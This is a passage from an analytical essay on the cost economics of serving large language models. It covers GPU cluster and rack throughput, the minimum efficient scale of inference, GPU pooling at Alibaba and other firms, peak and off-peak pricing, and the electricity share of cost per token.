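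The arithmetic is sound. Both figures assume that a node costs $21 an hour, so the whole gap comes from output, which is 270 tokens a second for the single node and about 22,300 per node in the cluster. But these outputs come from quite different tests. LMSYS's result for the cluster was the work of a large team with help from NVIDIA engineers, while the single node's result comes from a benchmark that one developer posted on GitHub.

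The tests also differ in speed. The cluster gave each user about 11 tokens a second, which falls between the node's two settings, so neither the 80-fold nor the 36-fold gap is a comparison at equal speed. Yuan and Long also count all 96 GPUs as decoding, although LMSYS used only 72 for that. Dividing the cost of the whole cluster by the output of those 72 would raise the cluster's figure from 26 cents to 35 and reduce the larger gap to about 60-fold.

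The single node also ran far slower than its memory should allow. Sixteen requests use about 102 of the 256 experts in each layer, so at four bits per weight the node has to read roughly 138 gigabytes per step. Eight H100s can read that much in 5.2 milliseconds, which would produce about 3,100 tokens a second, more than 11 times the benchmark's 270. Mazurek and Schreiber assume that real systems reach half the rated memory speed, which would bring the cost to just under $4. That is still 14 times the cluster's cost, but most of the gap between $4 and $21 must come from software and communication delays inside the node.

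The $21 per million tokens is the cost of using an expensive node inefficiently, and a small operator has better options, including a much cheaper machine. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU, can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 for a single user at nearly 20 tokens a second. If it ran constantly over the two-year life that Yuan and Long assume, the hardware would cost about $8 per million tokens.

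Yuan and Long have a reason to stress how poorly one GPU node performs, because their paper argues for a rival chip, made by Skymizer, that needs fewer users. They thank Skymizer's chief executive for help with its prices and specifications. But they also point out that large GPU clusters remain cheaper than Skymizer's chip.

The minimum size also depends on how much memory each chip has. Garvey (2025), in *Performance analysis of DeepSeek R1 AI Inference using vLLM on ND-H100-v5*, says the model needs two nodes of H100s, and Yuan and Long fit it into one only by compressing its weights to four bits. The H200, which calculates at the same speed but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, can hold the uncompressed model in one node. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests both chips with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. At 50 tokens a second for each user, *Running DeepSeek R1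 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per chip, counting input and output, while *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, at 45 tokens a second for each user, the H200's throughput was only 2.4 times the H100's. Both comparisons include systems that span several nodes, so they show the value of memory per chip rather than the cost of a single node.

### Newer racks

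NVIDIA's newer systems connect 72 GPUs in one rack at high speeds previously available only within a node. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 7,583 decode tokens a second per GPU on the GB200 version in June, 2.7 times the H100 result. By September, LMSYS had reached 13,386, or 4.8 times the H100 result, using 48 of the GPUs.

Most of this improvement comes from technical progress rather than scale, since the new group was smaller than the 72 H100s it outperformed. The September result depended partly on storing most weights in four bits. At the precision used in the H100 test, the figure was 9,087, still 3.3 times the H100 result.

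SemiAnalysis offers a better test of size, because it compares the rack with chips of the same generation in ordinary eight-GPU servers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* ("performance per dollar") gives these costs per million tokens:

| Tokens per second for each user | B300 servers | GB300 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | $0.13 | $0.07 |
| 162 | $1.18 | $0.38 |
| 235 | $2.77 | $3.27 |

Inference on the rack costs about half as much as on B300 servers at the ordinary speed and about a third as much at the middle speed, but the rack loses its advantage at the highest. The B300 results may include several servers working together, in which case the gap with a single server would be wider. Still, a twofold or threefold advantage is far smaller than an 80-fold one.

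At July 2026 rental prices, SemiAnalysis estimates that either a GB200 or a GB300 rack costs 6 cents per million tokens when each user gets 85 tokens a second. The cost rises to about $2 at 219 tokens a second.

### How many requests fill a rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open, trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The rack has to read 500 gigabytes of weights for every decode step, which takes 868 milliseconds over 1,000 steps. Reading the KV cache adds 0.5 milliseconds per request. The calculations take 1.5 milliseconds per request, 1 for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer.

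The rack can work on the next batch's prompts while it reads memory for the current batch's answers, so the slower of the two jobs sets the time for a full cycle:

Cycle time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × batch size) and (1.5 × batch size)

Each cycle produces 1,000 tokens per request. The costs below assume $2 per GPU-hour, or $144 an hour for the rack.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
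|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,400 | $3.50 |
| 100 | 109,000 | $0.37 |
| 870 | 667,000 | $0.06 |
| More than 870 | 667,000 | $0.06 |

The article gives inconsistent values for two figures, though neither inconsistency changes the shape of the curve. It first derives 0.3 milliseconds for the answer's calculations, then uses 0.5 in the sum. With 0.3, the output at 10, 100 and 870 requests stays the same, but the gain continues to about 1,090 requests and 769,000 tokens a second. The article also gives the rack's output before corrections for real-world losses as 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another.

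The simplifications matter more, especially for small batches. Epoch AI notes that a small batch does not use every expert, so the rack would read less data than the formula assumes. By calculation, ten requests would use just over a quarter of DeepSeek's 256 experts. The basic model also ignores all communication delays between the GPUs, which has the opposite effect.

To correct for such losses, Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of the previous version of Kimi. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the rack's estimated output to about 400,000 tokens a second, which costs 10 cents per million tokens at $2 per GPU-hour. The largest systems in the test data were much smaller than a full rack, so this figure is still partly an extrapolation.

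The correction also means that 870 requests are probably too few. A delay of 5 milliseconds per token limits each user to 200 tokens a second, so 870 users could receive at most 174,000 tokens a second in total. Reaching 400,000 tokens a second would take at least 2,000 requests, although speculative decoding could reduce this if the delay applies to each step rather than each token. At 35 tokens a second per user, the slowest speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable, the rack would serve about 11,400 requests at once.

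An operator may get most of the saving before its rack is full, with little more than half the maximum traffic. When LMSYS reduced the batch on its GB200s from 1,408 requests per GPU to 768, output fell by only about a tenth. However, these were very large batches, with each user getting about 10 tokens a second.

### The minimum efficient scale of inference

One well-filled rack is therefore a reasonable estimate of the minimum efficient scale for a model of this size. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $1.3 million a year. At 400,000 tokens a second, it would serve about 24,000 people who each send one request a minute and get a 1,000-token answer.

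The smallest efficient installation has shrunk quickly. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the smallest decode unit as 320 GPUs, and two months later DeepSeek was using 144. A 144-GPU decode unit and the prefill nodes needed to supply it came to about 250 GPUs, or $4.4 million a year. For Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model like K2.6, LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an installation of 128 H200s. Prefill units have shrunk by a larger factor, from 32 GPUs at DeepSeek to between two and four in LMSYS's GB200 tests. Larger models raise the minimum, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

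The leading providers are far above this minimum. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Google was producing about 130 million output tokens a second across all its products, based on Google's own figure of 1.2 billion total tokens a second and an assumed eight input tokens for each output token. At 400,000 output tokens a second per rack, that would take 325 racks. This measures Google's traffic, not its number of machines, because Google uses mostly its own chips and many models smaller than Kimi. DeepSeek's entire output in February 2025 would have needed about five racks.

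By this measure the market has room for many efficient providers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about four times as many tokens as Google, and that combined volume would fill about 1,400 racks. A company with a single full rack would have less than a tenth of one percent of the market, and by Bain's reasoning a rival with 325 racks has only duplicated the same plant 324 times. Yuan and Long conclude that only operators with "hyperscale demand" can justify an expert-parallel cluster, but they price one at $4–13 million, which many medium-sized companies could afford.

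A single large customer could fill several racks. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If there was one output token for every 25 input tokens, as is typical of coding tools, that is about 77 billion output tokens a day. A rack produces fewer tokens with such long prompts, perhaps 120,000 a second, so Meta's staff would need about seven racks.

Several things raise the minimum efficient size for a real business. Requests for different models cannot share a batch, so a provider that offers ten large models needs enough traffic to fill ten racks. Capacity is also added one rack at a time, so a company with slightly more work than one rack can handle has to pay for a second. Guaranteeing fast answers hurts small installations most. Mazurek and Schreiber found that a guarantee of 20 tokens a second limited batch size much more on 32 H100s than on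 a rack with faster connections.

Software may be a larger obstacle than hardware. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, AMD's engineers improved its performance on AMD chips more than a hundredfold in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. A large provider can spread the cost of such work over hundreds of racks, which is an economy of the firm, not the plant. But much of the software is free, so a provider with one rack can use it without paying for its development. DeepSeek published its communication and load-balancing code, LMSYS built on it, and the rival program vLLM has since reached 2,200 tokens a second per H200 with the same approach.

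The disadvantage of being small is therefore greatest well below the size of a commercial provider. A company with 500 employees, each sending one request a minute, would use about 2% of a rack. It could run a smaller model on fewer chips, but running this one privately would mean paying for capacity it could not fill.

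## Alibaba's shared GPUs and the problem of uneven demand

A full rack is cheap per token only while requests keep arriving. Most customers send requests unevenly, and an operator that buys enough GPUs for the busiest moment still pays for them when demand is lower. Alibaba Cloud has an extreme form of this problem because its Model Studio service offers thousands of models, most of which have hardly any users.

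*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of traffic for 779 models on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs, or about 5,300. Slides by Xiang and colleagues give the sample's length as one hour, but the paper's average of 0.037 requests a second for each unpopular model implies about a day.

### Switching models between tokens

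The simplest remedy is to put several models on one GPU, but memory soon runs out. The weights of Alibaba's models average 25 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU holds two or three. Another remedy is to keep the weights in the server's main memory and load a model onto a GPU when a request for it arrives. Earlier systems did this, but they let each model finish its current answers before they replaced it. That limits the saving, because answers take a long time to write. If requests arrive at random, the share of models in use at any moment is:

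Share in use = 1 − e^(−requests per second × seconds per request)

A model that receives 0.037 requests a second, each taking 16.8 seconds, is busy about 46% of the time. A hundred such models would keep about 46 GPUs occupied, although together they receive fewer than four requests a second.

Alibaba's system, Aegaeon, interrupts a model mid-answer to run another on the same GPU. This works because a GPU can generate tokens faster than the service has promised to deliver them. In one of the paper's examples, three models share a GPU that needs 25 milliseconds per token, and each user expects a token every 100 milliseconds. The GPU runs the first model for three seconds, which gives each of that model's users 120 tokens, then does the same for the second and third. If the switches take three seconds in total, a full round lasts 12 seconds. The system releases one token every 100 milliseconds,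 so 120 tokens also last 12 seconds and no user sees a pause.

At each switch, the GPU moves the KV caches of unfinished answers into main memory and loads the next model's weights and caches. Starting ordinary inference software for a model with 13 billion weights took up to 26.9 seconds. Aegaeon leaves the software running and replaces only the weights and caches, which took less than a second. In about half of switches, the GPU had already loaded the next model, so there was almost no delay. Separate GPUs handle prefill, so a new request doesn't have to wait for a decode turn.

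In a laboratory test, Aegaeon served 70 models with ten decode GPUs. Xiang and colleagues describe this as seven models per GPU, but the test also used six GPUs for prefill, so the ratio across all 16 was 4.4. The conditions were also undemanding. Each model received one request every ten seconds, and the first token could take up to ten seconds. When the researchers cut the limits to two seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, Aegaeon did no better than a system that kept two models permanently on each GPU.

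### What the trial saved

Alibaba used Aegaeon in production to serve 47 models that had previously occupied 1,192 NVIDIA H20 GPUs. Aegaeon needed 213, or 82% fewer, and the researchers saw no missed speed targets over 70 hours.

The old arrangement was easy to improve on. Of the 47 models, 28 were small enough to run on one GPU and the other 19 used four each, so one copy of every model would have fitted on 104 GPUs. Alibaba had been using more than 11 times that number, and Aegaeon still used twice that number. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from sharing the spare capacity that Alibaba had reserved for each model's busy periods and breakdowns, rather than from packing many models onto each GPU.

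Average "GPU utilization" rose to 48.1%, from 13.3% on a GPU serving the least busy model and 33.9% on one serving the busiest. The paper doesn't define the term, but it seems to mean the share of time a GPU is busy. If all 1,192 of the original GPUs were busy at least 13.3% of the time, their combined busy time equalled that of at least 159 GPUs running continuously, compared with 102 for the 213 GPUs at 48.1%. If traffic was similar, the same requests took at least a third less busy time, which may be because requests that used to run alone on separate GPUs now shared a batch.

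The 82% saving also applies only to unpopular models. If Alibaba achieved it on all 5,300 GPUs it reserved for them, it would free about 4,350, or 15% of the 30,000.

### The arithmetic of pooling

A shared reserve can be smaller because customers rarely all need it at once. Suppose that N customers have the same average demand and vary independently of one another. Their total demand grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation of the total, the usual measure of how far it strays from its average, grows only with the square root of N. If the total follows a bell curve, capacity of 2.33 standard deviations above the average is enough 99% of the time. Load utilisation is then:

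Load utilisation = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.33 × v ÷ √N)

Here v is the standard deviation of one customer's demand divided by its average. The table uses v = 1, so each customer's demand has a standard deviation equal to its average. The costs are for the $2-an-hour machine that produces tokens at 56 cents per million when full.

| Customers | Spare capacity, in customers' average demand | Load utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
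|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 30% | $1.85 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 58% | $0.96 |
| 100 | 23 | 81% | $0.69 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 93% | $0.60 |
| 10,000 | 233 | 98% | $0.57 |

This is a true economy of scale, since a lone customer cannot remove the disadvantage by buying a different machine. But the savings diminish quickly. The first hundred customers cut the cost by 63%, and the next 9,900 cut it by only another 17%.

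The benefit of adding customers shrinks at a rate that depends on v. A customer who uses the service at random 1% of the time has a standard deviation ten times the average, so an operator needs a hundred times as many such customers to reach the same utilisation as when v is 1. Ten thousand of them give only 81%. The bell curve also describes a single customer poorly, because demand cannot fall below zero and may have rare, very high peaks. The 30% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a company on its own.

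Pooling also steadies demand less when customers differ in size. If one customer accounts for a fifth of all demand, the pool can be no steadier than one of 25 equal customers, which limits utilisation to 68% however many small customers join. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of billions of requests to Model Studio, found that a few of the largest clients caused most of the bursts, while most clients were stable and predictable.

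### Customers who sleep at the same time

The formula fails when customers' demand rises and falls together. If the correlation between any two customers' demand is only 0.1, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, demand from a pool of a million customers is no steadier than demand from ten independent ones. Utilisation then never exceeds 58%.

Real customers' demand does rise and fall together. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a platform with 9,174 models and about 315,000 users, and found daily and weekly cycles that persisted throughout the year. For one popular model, many users became active within the same few days, possibly because related accounts were running the same application. Demand for a heavily used model can also fluctuate. The *Aegaeon* paper shows that, on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs, traffic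 to a popular model sometimes exceeded the capacity that Alibaba had reserved for it.

The daily cycle sets a firm limit. An operator that buys enough GPUs for the peak, and has no other work for them, cannot have a load utilisation above average demand divided by peak demand. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MOLT*, compare weekly peaks with averages in three published traces:

| Trace | Peak ÷ average | Highest possible load utilisation |
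|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, conversation | 1.7 | 59% |
| Microsoft Azure, code | 3.0 | 33% |
| BurstGPT | 4.1 | 24% |

BurstGPT is a small trace, with 5.29 million requests over four months, or about one every two seconds. A larger pool would smooth out some of its unevenness. On the day for which DeepSeek published data, its load was steadier than any of these, with an average node count about 82% of the peak.

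The demand cycle lowers utilisation for operators of every size, so it does not close the gap between them. If demand at the busiest hour is 1.7 times the average and customers otherwise behave as in the pooling table, one customer alone reaches about 18% utilisation and a pool of 10,000 reaches about 57%, more than three times as much.

A company that rents its GPUs can return some of them when demand falls. But starting a new copy of a model can take several minutes, and Yang and colleagues found that demand for KV cache memory can more than triple in ten seconds. Each copy therefore needs spare capacity, and one commercial system for adding and removing copies has a default target of only 60% GPU utilisation. Flexible rental also costs more per hour, because the cloud company has to recover the cost of the hours when its GPUs are idle. *SkyWalker* (2025) estimates that renting on demand,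 even with perfect timing, would cost 2.2 times as much as reserving enough GPUs for the combined peak of several countries.

### Filling the quiet hours

Serving several time zones from one pool of GPUs raises average use because the peaks come at different hours. Using conversations from six countries, *SkyWalker* calculates that building for the combined peak costs 40.5% less than building for each region's own peak. The conversations come from WildChat, which contains about one million from a 13-month period, or roughly 2,500 a day. With so few conversations, random variation probably exaggerates each region's peak, and therefore the saving.

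People are also spread unevenly around the globe. Traffic on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied still peaked in the afternoon and evening, Greenwich time, and was low at night and on weekends. Sending a request to a distant data centre adds delay, and moving a conversation between machines can mean recomputing its KV cache or storing a second copy. Nixon and colleagues saw caches duplicated this way at busy times within a single service.

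Training can use the GPUs that inference leaves idle at night, as it does at DeepSeek. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROSE* that switching GPUs between the two jobs is too slow, because loading a model takes tens of seconds and traffic can jump within one second. In a Microsoft trace, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average traffic of the surrounding five minutes. The paper's system keeps both models on each GPU and gives customers priority. It sped up one kind of training by 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed set of GPUs, without breaking the limits on response time. DeepSeek's experience suggests that slower switching is good enough when a large service has a predictable lull of several hours.

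Tencent, another large Chinese internet company, fills much shorter gaps. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs non-urgent inference on about 8,050 GPUs and pauses it within a millisecond when a customer's request arrives. Over one week the GPUs spent 34.6% of their time on this extra work, while customers waited less than 5% longer for the first token. The extra work would otherwise have needed 2,170 GPUs, or 27% of the fleet. This share is lower than 34.6% because work on a borrowed GPU has less free memory and gets interrupted.

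Idle GPU time is more useful when the GPU can switch jobs quickly. In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) replayed a week of traffic to 1,100 GPUs that serve rarely used models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. If an idle model could resume in five seconds, other work could use 38% of all GPU time. If it took four minutes, the share fell below 8%, even with the best settings for each model. Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but periods longer than an hour made up most of the idle time. The 38% is an upper limit because it assumes that other work is always available and ignores the difficulty of finding several free GPUs in the same server.

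Filling idle GPUs also requires enough other work. A service whose peak demand is 1.7 times its average needs 0.7 tokens of non-urgent work for every urgent token to fill its machines completely. A company does not strictly need to be large to do this. A small company with a large backlog of documents to process could run its own GPUs all night. Even a large chatbot provider could not do so without training or batch work.

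### Prices that move demand

Providers can also offer discounts to customers who are willing to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI charge half price for batch work, as does Doubleword, a smaller company that mainly sells it. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists a million output tokens at 18 cents for an immediate answer, 14 cents for an intermediate service and 9 cents for an answer within 24 hours.

DeepSeek now varies its price by the clock. As of September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gave these rates for a million output tokens:

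| Model | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | $1.32 | $0.66 |
| V4 Pro | $3.96 | $1.98 |

Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday, or 35 of the week's 168 hours. In February 2025, DeepSeek offered a night discount every day from 00:30 to 08:30. TMTPost (2025) reported that the discount was 50% for V3 and 75% for R1.

Fortune (2026) reported that the new peak rate was more than four times what DeepSeek charged before 16 August, so even the off-peak rate was more than double the old price. The change combined a large general increase with an incentive to move work to quieter hours, and only the incentive is evidence about uneven demand.

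Anthropic's subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, and the company has used limits instead of prices to shift when they use Claude. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled the amount they could use in a five-hour session, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. New York time on weekdays (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Late that month, it made session allowances run out faster during those weekday hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that about 7% of users would reach limits they had not reached before. Weekly limits stayed the same, so this change moved usage to other hours without reducing the total subscribers had paid for.

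Anthropic's busy period begins two hours after DeepSeek's ends. A cloud company renting GPUs to customers in both markets could in principle serve both peaks with the same machines, although distance and rules on where companies may process data would limit this.

An extra token in a quiet hour can cost the operator far less than half as much as an average one. The $2-an-hour machine costs about $1.90 an hour before electricity, whether or not it is used, so filling an idle hour adds at most 10 cents. An operator that could use the hour for training gives up more than that by selling it cheaply. It is therefore hard to infer the exact cost of off-peak tokens from discounts. Discounts also shift demand only from customers who can wait, and someone who needs help with a letter at ten in the morning will rarely wait until midnight.

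### How busy production GPUs are

Published utilisation figures range from 4% to 60%, but they measure different things.

| What the figure covers | Figure | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's pooled GPUs over 70 hours (Xiang and colleagues) | 48.1% | Busy share, probably |
| Ant Group's GPUs for rarely used models, over a week (Shi and colleagues) | 52% | Busy share |
| Time that Tencent's GPUs spent on non-urgent work (Liu and colleagues) | 34.6% | Busy share, for that work alone |
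| Default target of one system for adding GPUs (Yang and colleagues) | 60% | Busy share, probably |
| Eight GPUs replaying a day of real traffic (Gao and colleagues) | 18.9% | Arithmetic utilisation, roughly |
| Average demand ÷ peak demand in three traces (Yang and colleagues) | 24–59% | Upper limit on load utilisation |

*C2CServe* (2026) reports that the median active model in a three-week Alibaba trace had no requests in 96% of hours. A GPU reserved for that model would therefore have had work in only 4% of hours. The models' busy periods often fell at different times, so their combined demand was smoother, as Aegaeon requires.

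Ant Group's figure counts a GPU as idle only after a minute without requests, so it overstates the time GPUs spend working. It also leaves out about 3,000 GPUs that the company kept ready for rarely used models that had no customer traffic. With those included, the busy share falls to about 14%. The share would be much higher for popular models, because the researchers chose services that had received at most one request every 20 seconds on the day of selection.

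Gao and colleagues' figure of 18.9% is a measure of processor activity on the chip in an experiment with a small model, not in a live fleet. Siavashi and colleagues found that such counters can include padding, so the share of useful arithmetic was probably lower.

None of these studies measured load utilisation directly, so their busy shares cannot be converted into a cost per token.

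## Electricity for a gigawatt campus and for a household

Batching and pooling lower the cost per token by raising the number of tokens a machine produces in an hour. Cheaper electricity lowers it by reducing the machine's hourly cost. American industrial customers pay about half as much per kilowatt-hour as households. The value of such a discount to a large data centre depends on electricity's share of the cost per token.

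### What a gigawatt costs

The one-gigawatt data centre in Epoch AI's model contains only GB200 racks and costs $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment. The model assumes electricity at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, a power overhead of 1.14 and an average draw of 71% of capacity. Each megawatt of equipment therefore uses:

1 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 = 7,090 megawatt-hours a year

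At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $591,000, or 7% of the total. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the average American household's consumption at 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so the whole campus uses as much electricity as about 670,000 homes.

The building probably costs about twice as much as the power. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives American construction costs of $8–12 million per megawatt, and Epoch AI counts 13 cents a year for each dollar spent on facilities. Combining the two gives a rough breakdown:

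| Item | Cost per megawatt per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.6 million | 7% |
| Building | $1.0–1.6 million | 12–18% |
| Servers and network, plus maintenance, staff, land and taxes | $6.3–6.9 million | 75–81% |

Construction costs also vary with location. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre would cost $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. Spread over the building's life, the difference is about $520,000 a year for each megawatt, nearly as much as the American site would spend on power per megawatt. A Chinese operator would lose some of that saving, because export controls leave it with less efficient chips.

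Epoch AI's total is 21% below the $10.8 million per megawatt in the model it builds on, which was for a site one-tenth the size. The drop is weak evidence for economies of scale, because Epoch AI also replaced H100 servers with GB200 racks and updated several prices.

Only the electricity price varies in the next table. The last column assumes that tokens cost 10 cents per million at Epoch AI's electricity price, which is about what they cost on a full GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 at $2 per GPU-hour.

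| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per megawatt per year | Share of total cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $0.28 million | 3.5% | 9.6 cents |
| 6 cents | $0.43 million | 5% | 9.8 cents |
| 8.34 cents | $0.59 million | 7% | 10.0 cents |
| 10 cents | $0.71 million | 8% | 10.1 cents |
| 18 cents | $1.28 million | 14% | 10.8 cents |

Paying 4.5 times as much for power raises the cost per token by 12%. Adding a second request to a batch of one has a larger effect, nearly halving the cost per token. Electricity's share of the total cost depends on the load as well as the price. If the equipment drew its full capacity all year, with an overhead of 1.2, electricity at 6 cents would make up about 7% of the total instead of 5%.

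### Why the household pays more

In August 2026, US households paid an average of 18.16 cents a kilowatt-hour, commercial customers 14.47 cents and industrial customers 9.64 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). If Epoch AI's data centre paid the household rate instead of the industrial one, its total cost would rise by 7%. A home computer has a different mix of costs, so the electricity rate may matter more to its owner.

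German statistics divide electricity prices into parts, which shows where such a gap comes from. BDEW (2026), the German energy industry's association, reports these figures for the second half of 2025, in euro cents per kilowatt-hour. The large user consumes 70 to 150 gigawatt-hours a year.

| Part of the price | Household | Large industrial user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and supply | 15.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
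| Use of the network | 11.3 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| Taxes and levies | 12.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Total | 38.7 | 14.4 | 24.3 |

Taxes and levies account for 44% of the difference. More than half of that is value-added tax, which the industrial figure excludes because businesses can reclaim it. Small firms can reclaim it too, so this part of the difference depends more on whether the user is a business than on how much electricity it uses.

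The network accounts for another 35%. EIA says that industrial customers can take electricity at higher voltages, which makes it cheaper to deliver. This is a real economy in Bain's terms, because the supplier needs less equipment and loses less power on the way.

Bargaining over the price of the energy itself could explain at most the remaining 21%, and other causes account for part of that. A supplier has to bill and serve thousands of households to sell as much power as one factory buys. Electricity also usually costs most to provide in the afternoon and early evening, so a customer that runs all night buys a larger share of its power in cheaper hours. The statistics do not separate these effects.

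Customers far smaller than a gigawatt campus get most of the discount. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 72-GPU rack costs $1.3 million a year. In Epoch AI's model, that corresponds to about 0.15 megawatts of equipment and one gigawatt-hour of electricity a year. German firms that used between 0.16 and 20 gigawatt-hours paid an average of 17.6 cents under new contracts in 2025, compared with 15.9 cents for users of 20 to 70 gigawatt-hours and 14.4 cents for the next band. The first average comes from a different survey, so the differences between the bands are approximate. Still, an operator with one rack could probably avoid most of the household premium, and moving to the largest band would save it only about 3 cents more. The campus would use nearly 50 times the upper limit of that band, and private contracts set the prices for such customers.

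British prices follow a similar curve, except that very small businesses paid more than the average household. Catalyst Commercial's *Business Energy Cost Index* (2026), which repeats official data, lists 35.0 pence per kilowatt-hour for very small businesses, 25.0 for medium ones and 21.9 for very large ones. The average household bill in the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026) works out at 31.7 pence.

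Location can affect the price of electricity more than the size of the customer does. Among the 48 contiguous American states, the average price across all customers in August 2026 ranged from 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in North Dakota to 29.0 cents in California, a gap more than twice as wide as the national gap between households and industry. In Europe, BDEW's figures for users of 70 to 150 gigawatt-hours range from 4.2 euro cents in Finland to 23.4 in Cyprus. In Hungary, such users paid 15.7 cents while households paid only 10.8. A small data centre can move to a region with cheap electricity as easily as a large one. A household cannot move just to run its computer more cheaply, but it can buy tokens from a data centre in such a region.

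### Cooling and power losses

Epoch AI's overhead of 1.14 is an annual average for data centres specialised in AI, taken from estimates by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the overhead at 1.4 when a site is working at its peak. That figure is the average of 1.44, from an Uptime Institute sample of data centres above 30 megawatts, and 1.35, from SemiAnalysis's estimate for AI sites. The annual average determines the power bill, but the grid connection has to be large enough for the peak, so a gigawatt of computing equipment may need a 1.4-gigawatt supply.

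A low overhead saves little money. If a small server room had an overhead of 1.6 and otherwise matched Epoch AI's model, its total cost would be less than 3% higher. The data centre may have no overhead advantage over a home computer, since a single machine can usually release its heat into the room without a separate cooling plant. This changes if the owner has to run an air conditioner because of it.

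The overhead figure also omits much of the power that does not reach the GPUs. Within a GB200 server, processors, network links and other parts raise consumption to 1.53 times that of the GPUs alone. Switches and management computers multiply this by 1.14. With the peak overhead of 1.4, the site draws 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs use.

### Fewer joules for each token

Batching reduces both the electricity and the hardware cost per token. A GPU with a model loaded draws power even when idle, and during decode it uses energy to fetch weights that every request in the batch can share.

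Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured this on H100 and H200 GPUs with the chips' built-in energy counters. They divide the energy of a batch into a fixed part, mostly for reading the prompts, and a part that grows with each decode step:

Energy per output token = (fixed energy + output tokens per request × energy per step) ÷ (batch size × output tokens per request)

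In one test, an H200 GPU ran a small Llama model with about a billion weights on 16 requests at once, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. It used 7.46 joules per output token when answers were 10 tokens long and 0.72 when they were 512 tokens long, although the total energy for the batch rose from 1,190 to 5,930 joules. These totals imply that the batch used about 1,100 joules regardless of answer length, plus 9.4 joules for each step, which generates one token per request. That is about 0.6 joules per token for each step, and longer answers could not bring the average below that at this batch size.

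A larger batch helped most when prompts were short. With answers of 10 tokens, increasing the batch from one request to 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when the prompt had 512 tokens, but only 1.17 when it had about 4,000. Each prompt has to be processed separately, and a long one can keep the GPU busy on its own. The short answers also left little decoding to share across the batch, so the 1.17 figure probably understates the savings for answers of ordinary length. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models needed much more energy per token than dense models when few requests ran at once, and that batching substantially narrowed the difference.

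Energy use per token can therefore affect the cost of electricity more than the price per kilowatt-hour does. Someone who ran the short-prompt requests one at a time, at the American household rate, would use 6.3 times as much energy per token as an operator who ran them in batches of 16, and would pay 1.9 times as much per kilowatt-hour. Before cooling, the electricity for each token would cost about 12 times as much, mostly because the requests were not batched.

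### Paying more to start sooner

If electricity is such a small part of the cost, an operator should be willing to pay extra to get it early. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have struggled to connect to the grid and have turned to generating power on site, typically with natural gas.

In Epoch AI's model, everything except electricity costs $7.9 billion a year, or about $22 million a day, whether or not the chips are running. The campus uses about 19.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds $194,000 a day. Even if on-site power cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, the premium would be $1.9 million a day. Starting one day earlier would avoid enough idle costs to cover 11 days of that premium, and starting six months earlier would cover more than five years.

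If this delay leaves chips idle for the first six months of a five-year life, they produce a tenth fewer tokens, which raises the non-electricity cost of each token by 11%. Raising the electricity price from 4 cents to 18 would add about as much to the cost of a token.

This calculation assumes that the operator has already bought the chips. An operator that knows its connection will be late can postpone the purchase, and may get better chips by waiting. It would then avoid most of the $22 million a day but lose the revenue it could have earned, which may be more or less than the savings.

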